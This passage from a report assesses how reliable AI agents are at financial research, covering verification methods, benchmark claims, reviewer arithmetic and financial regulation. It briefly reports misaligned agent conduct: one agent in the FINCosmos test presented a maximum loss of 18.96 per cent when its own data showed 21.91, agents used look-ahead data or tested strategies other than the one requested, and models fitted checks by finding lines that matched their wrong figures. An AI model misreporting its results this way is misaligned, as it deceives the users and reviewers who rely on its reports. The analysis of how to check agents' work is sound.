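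One result suggests that the ledger is not enough by itself. On the historical lookups, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.1 per cent in the harness with the ledger, while Codex with GPT-5.6 scored 80.4 per cent. The harnesses differ in other ways, so the ledger may not have caused the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike Mint-Ag, had also not been trained in the harness with the ledger.

Stored evidence can create new errors if the agent reuses it for the wrong question. The *FinVeriQA* prototype still relied on a sample file about the chipmaker AMD. When asked about the tone of Alphabet's annual report, it reused revenue notes from the previous question and presented AMD's growth as Alphabet's. An agent has to look up stored records by company, period and filing, not just by the name of the measure.

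### Checking an answer before submission

Another remedy is to split a draft answer into claims and test each one. *FinVeriQA* describes two systems that do this. FinGround tests each claim according to its type, recalculates any formula, and rewrites unsupported claims with citations. VeriFin looks up the values in the company's XBRL data and works out which calculation is needed without relying on the draft.

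In Vals AI's example answer about Netflix, a checker can verify the stated numbers by looking up the two totals and recalculating the percentage. To catch the misleading explanation, it also has to compare how much Netflix spent in each quarter. A checker that verifies only the stated numbers would approve the whole answer.

The easiest check to add is recalculating answers with code. On 100 financial calculations in *FinVeriQA*, Mistral-7B was right 29 per cent of the time and Ministral 3 8B, a newer small model, 72 per cent. GPT-5 was right on 49 of the 50 it attempted. Python's score of 100 per cent was guaranteed because it had also produced the answer key. Code takes a fraction of a millisecond per calculation and removes an important weakness of small models. The gain is small for strong models, and recalculation does not check whether the inputs or the formula are right.

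A checker that reads the same wrong evidence as the agent will usually miss the error. *FinVeriQA* tested this with 60 questions and passages from filings. The researchers changed one figure in each passage by 18 to 27 per cent and had Mistral-7B answer each question five times. The five answers agreed with one another slightly more often than when the model was given the correct passage, but the most common answer was wrong for every question.

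| Check on the answers from altered passages | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Is the figure in the passage the model read? | 35% |
| Is the figure in the original passage? | 77% |

The first check fails because the wrong figure is in the passage. The second check's result is an upper limit, because a working system has no copy known to be correct. The experiment was small and used a weak model, although DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern, with 68 and 90 per cent.

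Stronger models may be just as likely to accept false evidence. Du and Tang replaced the true values in 99 questions with invented ones and left the true values nearby as decoys. Their six models used the invented values 99.5 per cent of the time. This shows that the models took their answers from the supplied evidence rather than from memory, but it also means a wrong record in a ledger will probably end up in the answer.

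An independent source does not eliminate all errors. When the passages in *FinVeriQA* were correct, Mistral-7B still got about half of the questions wrong, and neither check caught any of those errors. Nandula's program accepted 944 wrong answers because the misread figures did appear in the filings. An automatic check also has to match the figure's labels to the question.

A second agent that reviews the first one's work can find faulty logic, but not a figure from the wrong year, if it is given only the first agent's extracts. The reviewer should start from the question and fetch the filing itself, which takes nearly as much work as answering the question again.

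Ma and colleagues compared FinDebate, a system in which agents challenge each other, with a basic system that searches once and then answers. A language model graded correctness from 0 to 5. FinDebate scored higher on all six sets of questions, including 3.17 to 2.21 on FinanceBench. But on 114 harder questions that required careful matching of periods and companies, it scored 2.23, while FinSage, a system built around better search, scored 3.55 with less than a quarter of the tokens. The systems differ in several ways, but debate seems to be a poor substitute for finding the right evidence.

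### Turning failures into instructions

FinSkillOps, a system by Ma and colleagues, is designed to keep an agent from repeating its mistakes. A language model reads each failed answer, proposes explanations and searches the filings to test them. When the same type of failure recurs, the model writes a "skill", a short instruction with conditions for when to apply it. The harness gives the agent the relevant skills when it plans its searches and again when it writes its answer.

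One skill repairs inconsistent percentages. A draft gave three product categories 60.7, 36.8 and 2.5 per cent of a company's 2023 sales. These shares looked plausible because they added up to 100, but they did not match the dollar amounts in the same answer. The agent's standard instructions already required it to state the period and the formula. The skill added a procedure for resolving conflicts, which was to take every figure from the same period and recalculate. The corrected shares were 64.3, 30.8 and 4.9 per cent.

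A new skill must improve the answers it was written for, must not break any previously correct answer in a protected set, and must stay inactive on questions outside its scope. Over twelve rounds, only six of 33 proposed skills passed all three tests. One rejected skill restricted agents to a single table row, which stopped them from adding up rows when they needed to. Another split questions into steps, which helped with hard questions but misdirected searches for simple ones.

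The share of answers that were not fully correct fell from 20.0 to 12.5 per cent on 200 questions used to monitor progress. On the 114 harder questions, the skills raised the score from 3.70 to 4.55 out of 5, and removing the skill for matching periods lowered it the most. The gains on three public tests were smaller, between 0.15 and 0.34 points.

All these gains may be overestimated, because the team also changed other parts of the system during the twelve rounds, and its records are too incomplete to confirm that the questions used to write the skills were separate from the test questions. The tests for new skills still look worthwhile, because two other methods of automatic self-improvement, which Ma and colleagues adapted for comparison, made the original system worse on average.

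Training a model on financial work is a more expensive form of specialisation. Mint-Cu, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way, got 42 per cent of the 27 public v2 questions completely right. None of the six open models of about 30 billion parameters in the same comparison exceeded 11 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, scored 57 per cent but cost 96 cents a question, compared with an estimated 7 cents for Mint-Cu. The main benefit of training therefore seems to be low cost rather than high accuracy. It is hard to tell how much training improved the scores, because Wang and colleagues give none for the Qwen models they started from.

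### Claims of 90 and 100 per cent

Some vendors report much higher scores. Bustamante and Provost report in *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance* that their research product, Fintool, answered 90 per cent of the Finance Agent questions correctly, compared with 55.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.3 per cent for o3.

Fintool scored 45 out of 50 on the public questions, but Bustamante and Provost do not say who graded its answers. The scores for Claude and o3 come from Vals AI's leaderboard, which uses private questions. Bustamante and Provost write that Claude completed only 28 of the 50 tasks and o3 only 24, but these numbers are the leaderboard percentages multiplied by 50.

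The general models that Wang and colleagues ran on the 50 public questions of version 1.1 are a fairer comparison. They scored between 58 and 72 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain Fintool's score of 90 per cent, since the 95 per cent Wilson interval for 45 correct answers out of 50 runs from 79 to 96 per cent. Fintool's direct access to filings and financial databases may well help, as the results with tagged data suggest. But anyone can see the answers to the public questions, so a developer can tune a product to them, even unintentionally. Lenient grading would also raise the score.

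Grosser (2026), in *We Scored 100% on the Finance Benchmark. Here's What That Actually Means*, makes a stronger claim with less support. Grosser, who founded the spreadsheet company Sourcetable, reports that its product scored 100 per cent but does not say how many questions it answered, which ones they were or who graded the answers. The article gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 67 per cent. Three days later, the best score on Vals AI's leaderboard was 64.37 per cent, for the newer Claude Opus 4.7, so the 67 per cent may come from a different test.

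A perfect score would be slightly suspicious even with full details, because it requires matching every debatable answer in the key. Vals AI has published another answer to the Centene question from version 2. According to that answer, the insurer owed rebates on some plans but not as a whole company. It scored 60 out of 100, losing marks for not stating that Centene owed nothing.

Neither claim helps a firm choose a product. Vals AI licenses 450 more v2 questions for validation, and a firm could have someone other than the vendor run and grade them.

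### The same model with different tools

Jiang and colleagues tested their own research tools on the 27 public v2 questions. They kept Vals AI's agent loop, instructions and price-history tool but replaced the tools for searching, reading and calculating. With this setup, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 59.9 per cent with partial credit and 44.4 per cent on the all-pass measure (12 of 27 answers were perfect).

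Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same 27 questions with Vals AI's standard tools. That run is a better baseline for the partial-credit score than the v2 leaderboard, which uses different questions, although the score compares well with the 57.86 per cent with which Gemini 3.5 Flash led the leaderboard in June.

| Tools | Runs | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's standard tools | 3 | 43.2% (35 of 81) |
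| Jiang and colleagues' tools | 1 reported | 44.4% (12 of 27) |

The difference is about a third of one question. Better tools may still have helped, because a result of 12 out of 27 is consistent with an underlying rate from about 28 to 63 per cent.

The grading differed too. Jiang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash grade its own answers, and Wang and colleagues also failed any answer that contradicted the expert's. Changing the judge can shift a score by more than the difference in the table. On the investment research assignments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 63.0 when GPT-6 Astra graded its answers and 70.1 when another OpenAI model graded the same answers.

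Scores on small public question sets are a poor guide to scores on larger tests. In Wang and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed every check on only 26 per cent of the 27 public questions, far behind DeepSeek V4 Flash, although it was leading Vals AI's private test at the time of the June results. To find out whether new tools help, a firm would need to run the same model with the old tools and the new ones on several hundred private questions, and use the same judge for all the answers.

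## How much checking an agent's answers need

An agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right can still get many questions wrong. If a question takes five steps, all five must be right, and errors in different steps are independent, the agent will answer about 77 per cent of such questions correctly (0.95⁵). With ten steps, it will answer about 60 per cent correctly.

Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so more answers are entirely right than this calculation implies. FinFIRST, which checks the sources, figures and calculations in an answer separately, has 701 checks for 123 questions, an average of 5.7 per question. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on it, the model passed 87.59 per cent of the checks. If its errors had been independent, about 47 per cent of its answers would have passed every check (0.8759^5.7), but 69 per cent did.

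The model failed 87 checks across only 38 questions, an average of 2.3 per question. The failures cluster partly because one misread figure also makes the sum and the final percentage wrong. One missing answer, counted as failing all its checks, added slightly to the clustering.

Errors cluster in the same answers, which makes spot checks more useful. About 31 per cent of Claude Opus 5's answers failed at least one check. If a reviewer tests one item at random and finds it correct, the chance that something else in the answer is wrong falls from 31 to 21 per cent. If errors were independent, it would fall only from 53 to 46 per cent. Finding one error is also a reason to expect more, so the reviewer should redo everything that depends on the faulty figure.

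Long documents are riskier because they contain more claims. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, checked 1,440 memos with about 54 claims each. Official disclosures contradicted only 1.17 to 1.77 per cent of the claims, yet 37 to 41 per cent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If the errors were independent, 47 to 62 per cent of the memos would have contained one, so these errors cluster too.

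### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose an agent is right with probability p, and a reviewer catches a share r of its errors and discards those answers. The error rate among the answers she accepts is:

(1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If the agent is right 70 per cent of the time and the checker catches 80 per cent of its errors, she accepts 70 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100, so 7.9 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. To get that down to 1 per cent, she would have to catch about 97.6 per cent of the errors. If the agent were right 90 per cent of the time, she would have to catch about 91 per cent.

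A p of 0.7 is optimistic for hard analyst questions, since the best agent on Vals AI's test probably gets only about 60 per cent of its answers entirely right. With a p of 0.6, the error rate after the same reviewer's checks would be 11.8 per cent. But some of the test's checks that the agent fails would not matter to a particular firm, so each firm should measure p on its own questions, with its own definition of an error.

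The formula also assumes that the reviewer never discards a correct answer. If she discards a share f of them, the p in the denominator becomes p(1 − f), and the error rate rises. This effect was large for FinVerify, the checking system built by Guan and colleagues, which compares answers with filings using fixed rules and gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. Of 357 answers from financial agents, 190 were wrong, and FinVerify accepted only 21 of those. But it also failed to accept 98 of the 167 correct answers, so 23 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong, about twice what the simple formula predicts.

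The table applies measured catch rates to an agent that is right 70 per cent of the time. The human figures come from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos that contained planted errors.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging agents' financial answers | 37% | 7% | 23% |
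| Human experts judging AI ratings of videos | 44% | 10% | 21% |
| FinVerify, agents' financial answers | 89% | 59% | 10% |
| FinVerify, totals from tagged financial statements | 99% | 4% | 0.5% |

Only the last row meets the 1 per cent target, because a program can recompute a total from its tagged components. The 89 per cent is probably too high for new questions, since Guan and colleagues designed FinVerify around the same 190 errors. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was small and lacked some of the filing tables that FinVerify used. An analyst comparing a figure with a filing may also do better than someone judging a video.

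Adding a second AI reviewer helps, but the two can still miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by two models together found 56.7 per cent of the errors planted in code and analysis.

The share of errors caught also depends on how much the reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 40 briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. Twelve briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30 per cent, the reviewer checked everything and caught all twelve errors. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent, it checked nothing in 29 briefs and caught only three errors. A warning to treat the 3 per cent figure as unverified barely helped.

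People may behave similarly. Lijo reanalyses a study of consultants on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 per cent of the time, while those with GPT-4 and some training took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0 per cent of the time. The study does not show whether the consultants using GPT-4 trusted it too much or had little reason to check its answers.

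A firm should tell its reviewers the measured error rate for the type of question they are checking. If they saw only an average across all questions, they would check valuations too little, because agents do much worse on valuations than on earnings comparisons.

### When checking takes too long

Suppose an analyst needs T minutes to answer a question without help and c minutes to check an agent's answer, which is correct with probability p. If the answer is wrong, she has to start from scratch, so her expected time with the agent is c + (1 − p)T. The agent saves her time on average only if c is less than pT.

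The human experts in the test by Bigeard and colleagues took 16.8 minutes per question, not counting the time to review their answers. If p is 0.7, the agent saves time only if checking takes less than 11.8 minutes. This assumes that the analyst catches every error, can do other work while the agent runs, and gains nothing from a partly correct answer.

There is little direct evidence on how long checking takes in finance. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, according to Lijo. At the same ratio, checking the answer to one of these financial questions would take 4.5 minutes. The analyst would then spend an average of 9.5 minutes per question and save 7.3. If checking took 14 minutes, she would spend 19 and lose time, even though the agent was usually right.

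Traceable sources reduce c because the analyst does not have to repeat the search. For the Netflix question, she could open the two repurchase tables, compare two totals and redo one calculation.

A citation helps only if it leads to something the reader can check. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) distinguishes a citation, which a model can simply assert, from a "receipt", which another person can verify against a saved file. For a figure in a table, a useful receipt would include the row, column heading and units.

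When an answer fails an automatic check, it may be better to send it to a person than back to the model. Nandula gave ten small models a second attempt after a failed check. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed all the checks didn't fall for any model and rose significantly for four. On a second attempt, a model can keep its wrong number and find a line that happens to contain it.

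Easier checking can also reduce the number of errors that get through. In an example from Lijo's model, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Finding it saves 590 minutes, because a missed error wastes 600 minutes and a repair takes ten. Further checking is worthwhile until the chance that an error remains falls to 5 ÷ 590 = 0.85 per cent.

That stopping point is the same whether the agent starts with an error rate of 5 or 30 per cent. A more accurate agent therefore needs less checking, but just as many errors escape unless its error rate is already below 0.85 per cent. If better sources halved the time needed to find an error, half as many errors would escape. The exact figures are only illustrative, because the model assumes that the reviewer knows the agent's error rate and finds errors at a steady pace.

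### Does an agent know when it is wrong?

A firm could save much of this effort if agents declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. They can do this fairly well in narrow tasks. Nandula's models could reply "not found" when a figure was missing from the three pages supplied, and did so correctly between 77.6 and 100 per cent of the time.

Models seem to do worse when a problem with the question is less obvious. *RealFin* (2026) includes financial questions that lack a necessary fact, so the right choice is "none of the above". Most models chose one of the other options.

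An agent's stated confidence does not reliably show whether its answer is correct. Sánchez tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, running each question three times. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, the models gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72 per cent of their wrong answers, or about 50 per cent under a corrected grading. No model declined to answer, though the test gave no credit for doing so.

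The models differed greatly in how well their confidence showed a reviewer which answers to check. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90 for 118 of its 123 answers, and 81 per cent of those were right, so its confidence was little help. Claude Fable 5's confidence was more useful. Accepting only its answers with a confidence of at least 90 would have cut the error rate from 19 to 11 per cent, but would also have set aside 37 of its 118 answers, 23 of which were correct.

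Agents can also be badly overconfident about whole tasks. Outside finance, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Asking the agent to look for faults in the work gave the most realistic estimates. A firm could use the same instruction, but it would need to compare the estimates with actual results before relying on them.

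### When repeated runs agree

Running an agent several times can expose unstable answers. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) gave five models the same financial tasks 16 times with temperature, which controls random variation, set to zero. Two small models produced identical text every time, but only 12.5 per cent of the outputs from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, were identical.

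This measures repeatability, not accuracy. A change of wording counts as drift even if the figure is the same, and a model can repeat a wrong figure from run to run, as Mistral-7B did with the altered passages in FinVeriQA.

Agents can also reach the same decision by different routes. In Khatchadourian (2026), *Replayable Financial Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 cases of faulty financial data three times each. It made the same decision all three times in 84 per cent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26 per cent.

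The later *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) also compares the inputs and results of each tool call. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, decisions agreed across repeated runs 94 to 95 per cent of the time, but complete tool records agreed only 45 to 52 per cent of the time. In one case, the search in the first run found no past examples, while differently worded searches in the other two runs found a relevant one, yet all three runs reached the same decision. Many such differences are harmless, but a reviewer who sees only the decision cannot tell which ones matter.

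How often all of an agent's runs agree also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, three runs will all agree 73 per cent of the time and eight runs 43 per cent. A firm comparing two agents should therefore run both the same number of times.

Checking an answer with a second model from another company is better than running the first model again, but the two models' errors are still not independent. In Sánchez's test of six models, 47 per cent of the questions that any model failed were failed by at least four. The corrected grading lowers this to 14 per cent, though failures remain positively correlated. When two models disagree, there is good reason to send the answer to a person, but their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, particularly if both read the same bad source.

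### When the user approves

Many people who use financial agents cannot judge the work themselves. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a user's approval can be trusted. A language model played an investor or analyst with a trading strategy in mind, and revealed the details only when the agent asked. The agent had to find market data, test the strategy on past prices without using later information, and write a report. Programs then checked the data and recalculated the results.

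Four agents and one model without tools each attempted ten tasks three times, for a total of 150 sessions. The simulated user approved 35 of them (23 per cent), and every one of the 35 failed at least one program check. Many failed for several reasons:

- In 29, the agent supplied no record of trades or no prices, so nobody could reproduce the returns.
- In 15, it used data from after the cut-off or made trades before the signal that should have triggered them.
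- In 15, it tested a different strategy from the one the user wanted.

One user wanted to buy shares that had recently fallen and to limit the largest loss to 20 per cent. The agent instead chose shares that had recently risen. The user approved its report, which gave the largest loss as 18.96 per cent even though the agent's own data showed 21.91 per cent.

Under the residual-error formula, a user can reject most bad work and still be wrong about everything she approves. The simulated user rejected 115 of the 150 sessions, or 77 per cent. But no session met the full standard, so p was zero and every approval was a mistake.

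The standard was strict, and a missing trade record does not prove that the returns were wrong. Two of the checks failed in almost every session, and without those two checks, two of the 150 sessions would have passed. The agents also had little time, and 70 per cent of their turns reached the five-minute limit. Still, 33 of the 35 approved sessions had at least one of the three problems listed above. The tasks were possible, since an agent that could remember feedback from earlier attempts eventually passed all ten, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

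The user was a language model, so the 23 per cent is not an estimate of how often real investors would approve bad work. But a person reading the same reports would have had the same difficulty, because many of the errors were visible only in the underlying files. A language-model judge would have accepted 17 of the 35 sessions, although it agreed closely with human experts on the parts it graded.

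A non-expert's approval is reasonable evidence that a report is clear and seems to meet the request, but poor evidence that the results are right. A non-expert can still insist on the trades and prices, and have a program recalculate the results from them before reading the report.

### Which checks for which use

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how long a missed error takes to fix. Suppose the analyst spends 4.5 minutes checking each answer, catches 80 per cent of the errors and redoes those questions correctly. If p is 0.7, she saves about 8.3 minutes per question and misses six errors per 100 questions. The agent is worth using if each missed error takes less than 8.3 ÷ 0.06 = 138 minutes to fix. The analyst would probably also make some mistakes without the agent, which raises this limit.

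An error in a published figure or a trade could cost far more than an error in a list of companies to investigate. Where errors cost little, a firm may eventually be able to check only a sample of answers. If it checks 300 answers of the same type and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. It should restart the count when it changes the model, the tools or the type of question.

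| Use | What an error can do | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Screening companies for a closer look | Waste an analyst's time or hide a good candidate | Automatic checks of company, period and unit; a person checks a random sample, including companies the agent ruled out |
| First draft of a report | Survive into the final version | The analyst traces every figure she keeps to its row, column and units, reruns the calculations and compares the text with the tables |
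| Published figure | Mislead clients and force a correction | A program compares the figure with tagged data where possible; a second person answers the question from the filings before seeing the agent's answer |
| Input to a trade | Lose money before anyone notices | All the checks for a published figure; a program confirms that the data were available at the time and recalculates any test results; an expert approves; no trade goes ahead if a check fails or cannot be completed |

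## What financial regulators require of firms that use agents

A broker that publishes an agent's figure has the same legal duties as if an analyst had worked it out by hand. In the United States, these duties come from rules on supervision, research and record-keeping that predate agents. Most newer American documents about AI are only guidance.

| Rules or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover research agents? |
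|---|---|---|
| US rules for brokers | Binding | Yes, whatever technology the firm uses |
| US brokers' regulator on generative AI | Guidance | Yes |
| US bank supervisors on model risk | Guidance | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties starting in stages | Not as high-risk systems, if they only analyse companies |
| UK rules for financial firms | Binding | Yes, under general rules |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk | Issued, but first expectations start in October 2027 | Yes |

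### Binding rules and guidance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokers under the SEC's oversight. It published its latest annual oversight report on 9 December 2025. This was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client note from the law firm Debevoise. In the report's AI section, *GenAI*, FINRA states that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

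The oversight report creates no new legal requirements, as FINRA states in the introduction, but press coverage can make it sound stricter. For example, Chen (2026) writes in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* that firms "must now" set up pre-approval for uses of AI and have people review whatever customers see. FINRA says that firms "may want to consider" such steps.

American banks have separate guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, supervisors replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote in the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management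 of model risk.

Despite the exclusion, general expectations about risk management still apply to banks' use of agents, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The supervisors also plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

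The guidance covers complex methods that apply financial theory to produce estimates, which seems to include an elaborate valuation model. If an agent builds such a model in a spreadsheet, the guidance probably applies to the spreadsheet but, because of the footnote, not to the agent.

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems that analyse companies. The high-risk duties therefore cover an agent that judges a mortgage applicant but not one that judges whether Centene can repay its bonds. The Act originally applied those duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

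In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies mainly on its general rules rather than AI-specific ones. On 19 October 2026, Chen reports, it called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers to financial guidance for consumers. This came after Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advisers, found that 18 models gave wrong or incomplete answers about 57 per cent of the time. Saturn's questions covered subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that research company filings.

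Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance that covers agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms have a year to meet the first expectations and two years to meet the rest. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over an AI system's whole life. MAS cannot fine a firm simply for departing from its guidelines, but it can take the departure into account when it assesses the firm's risks. It plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance about agents.

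### Someone who answers for the work

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a reasonable system of supervision, with a licensed supervisor responsible for each type of business. In the UK, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities, and the FCA can take action against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Singapore's guidelines hold the board and senior management accountable. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that they also make firms accountable for AI that others supply. A bank in Singapore therefore could not excuse a wrong figure by citing a vendor's accuracy claims.

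Naming a responsible manager gives somebody the authority to decide which work an agent may do, though it won't stop the agent from copying the wrong column. FINRA warns that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for complex, industry-specific tasks. The manager could let an agent look up revenue but bar it from working on takeover multiples until it does better on the firm's own tests.

### Testing before use

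FINRA suggests that firms test a system's accuracy and reliability, but gives few details. The bank guidance is more detailed, and a bank could apply its methods to agents, though it isn't required to. Under that guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it needs the model urgently, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The people who challenge the model should be independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get it changed. Banks should also validate products they get from vendors.

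A sensible test for a research agent would include cases that agents repeatedly get wrong, such as a company whose financial year ends in March, an amended annual report and a stock split. This could expose systematic errors of retrieval, grounding and synthesis before the agent produces anything for a client. It would not catch an isolated slip, such as reading the nine-month column for the wrong year in one filing out of hundreds.

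A test result can also go out of date. FINRA suggests that firms record which model version they used and when, because a new version may make different mistakes. Singapore's draft guidelines likewise covered testing, monitoring and change management, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### Records that let someone trace a figure

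SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 and FINRA Rule 4511 require American brokers to keep business records. The SEC rules also set how long brokers must keep them and in what format, as Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* explains. AI-generated text can count as a communication that the firm must review and keep, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025).

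FINRA's guidance goes further and suggests storing logs of prompts and outputs. To trace a wrong figure to the step that failed, a firm may also need records of the agent's tool calls and the text they returned.

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. It warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain".

### Review by a person

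FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a licensed supervisor to approve most communications with retail investors before the firm uses them. A specially qualified supervisory analyst can approve research reports. Rule 2241, on research about shares, requires procedures designed to ensure that the facts in a report come from reliable information, which should catch some ungrounded claims. It also requires a reasonable basis for any price target and a clear explanation of the valuation method. A reviewer who applies that rule properly should notice a target that doesn't follow from the report's forecast.

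The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification requires analysts to certify that the views in a report are their own and to disclose whether their pay depends on those views. Because the certification concerns sincerity, an analyst can truthfully sign a report whose conclusion they believe, even if it is based on an agent's wrong figure. They cannot truthfully sign if they pass on an agent's recommendation without forming a view.

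FINRA found that the most common use of generative AI at its member firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them. Anyone reviewing a summary also needs the original document, because summaries can lose important context. Reviewers also need to see the evidence for an answer, which many correct answers omit.

Agents that act on their own findings leave less time for review. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes six types of agent that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore. None is specifically for investment research, but one devises trading strategies and carries out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. If such an agent misreads a filing, someone reviewing its work at the end of the day will find the mistake after the agent has traded on it.

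### No minimum accuracy

Neither FINRA's guidance on AI nor the bank guidance sets a minimum accuracy rate. The bank guidance refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself. Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no number.

A single error-rate threshold would be hard for regulators to defend, because agents' scores vary so much between types of question that a firm could pass almost any threshold by testing its agent on easy ones. But without a threshold, two firms can both describe their agents as "tested" while accepting very different error rates, and their clients can't tell. Regulators could reduce this problem without setting a threshold by asking firms to record the error rate they measured, the type of question they tested and what they counted as an error.

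### Errors that get past review

In a Macabacus survey of people in finance, reported by Randall (2026), 62 per cent of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year. The headline, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, overstates this result, because the survey measured what individuals believed, and some of the errors may never have left the firm.

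Macabacus sells software to finance teams and has an interest in showing that they need better checks. It surveyed its 75,000 users, but Randall doesn't say how many replied. Of those who believed an error had got through, 46 per cent chose "probably, but no one noticed". So 29 per cent of all respondents only suspected an error, while another 33 per cent presumably had firmer grounds. The survey is reasonable evidence that people distrust their firms' checks, but poor evidence of how often errors reach clients or how serious they are.

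The answers about those checks are probably more reliable, because people know more about their firm's procedures than about errors nobody found. Only 23 per cent of firms had a full set of safeguards, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand checks and a structured review. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 36 per cent worked at firms with none of these. Among junior staff, 43 per cent said that AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29 per cent of senior staff. Junior staff often produce the drafts, so some may be passing work to senior colleagues with too little checking.

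In February 2023, Microsoft publicly demonstrated its Bing chatbot on quarterly results from the clothing retailer Gap. The chatbot said that Gap's gross margin, adjusted for an impairment charge, was 37.4 per cent. That was the unadjusted figure, and the adjusted one was 38.7 per cent. It also gave an operating margin of 5.9 per cent, a number that appears nowhere in the results. Current agents are far better, but they still make the first kind of mistake, in which they copy a figure correctly but mislabel it.

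The SEC has also charged firms with making false claims about their use of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. Although the cases concerned marketing rather than wrong analysis, they are a warning to any firm that advertises its agent's accuracy. Chen reports that SEC examiners are now checking whether such claims are true.

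### Does review cancel the savings?

ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, told MAS that part of its draft on AI "could impose unnecessary burdens and impede innovation". ASIFMA wanted oversight to depend on how a firm uses AI and what harm could result, and it asked MAS to build on existing technology rules so that firms would not have to run two similar processes.

In the Macabacus survey, 85 per cent of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. If an agent is right 70 per cent of the time, using it with half an hour of checking saves time only when the task would take an analyst more than about 43 minutes. Most single-figure questions take less than that. The checking is worthwhile for a financial model that would take an expert 18 hours, provided that half an hour is enough to find the errors.

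Supervisors have mostly replied that firms should match the amount of review to the risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) lets firms decide how to meet its expectations, given the nature and scale of their use of AI. Its draft proposed giving firms one year to meet all of these expectations, but the final version allows two years for the controls over a system's life.

In July 2026, FINRA proposed changes to Rule 2210, partly because of advances in generative AI (FINRA, 2026). FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* explains that FINRA considers advance approval hard to manage when AI produces large volumes of content. Under the proposal, each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which retail communications need approval before use. The comment period closed on 11 September, and FINRA needs SEC approval to change the rule.

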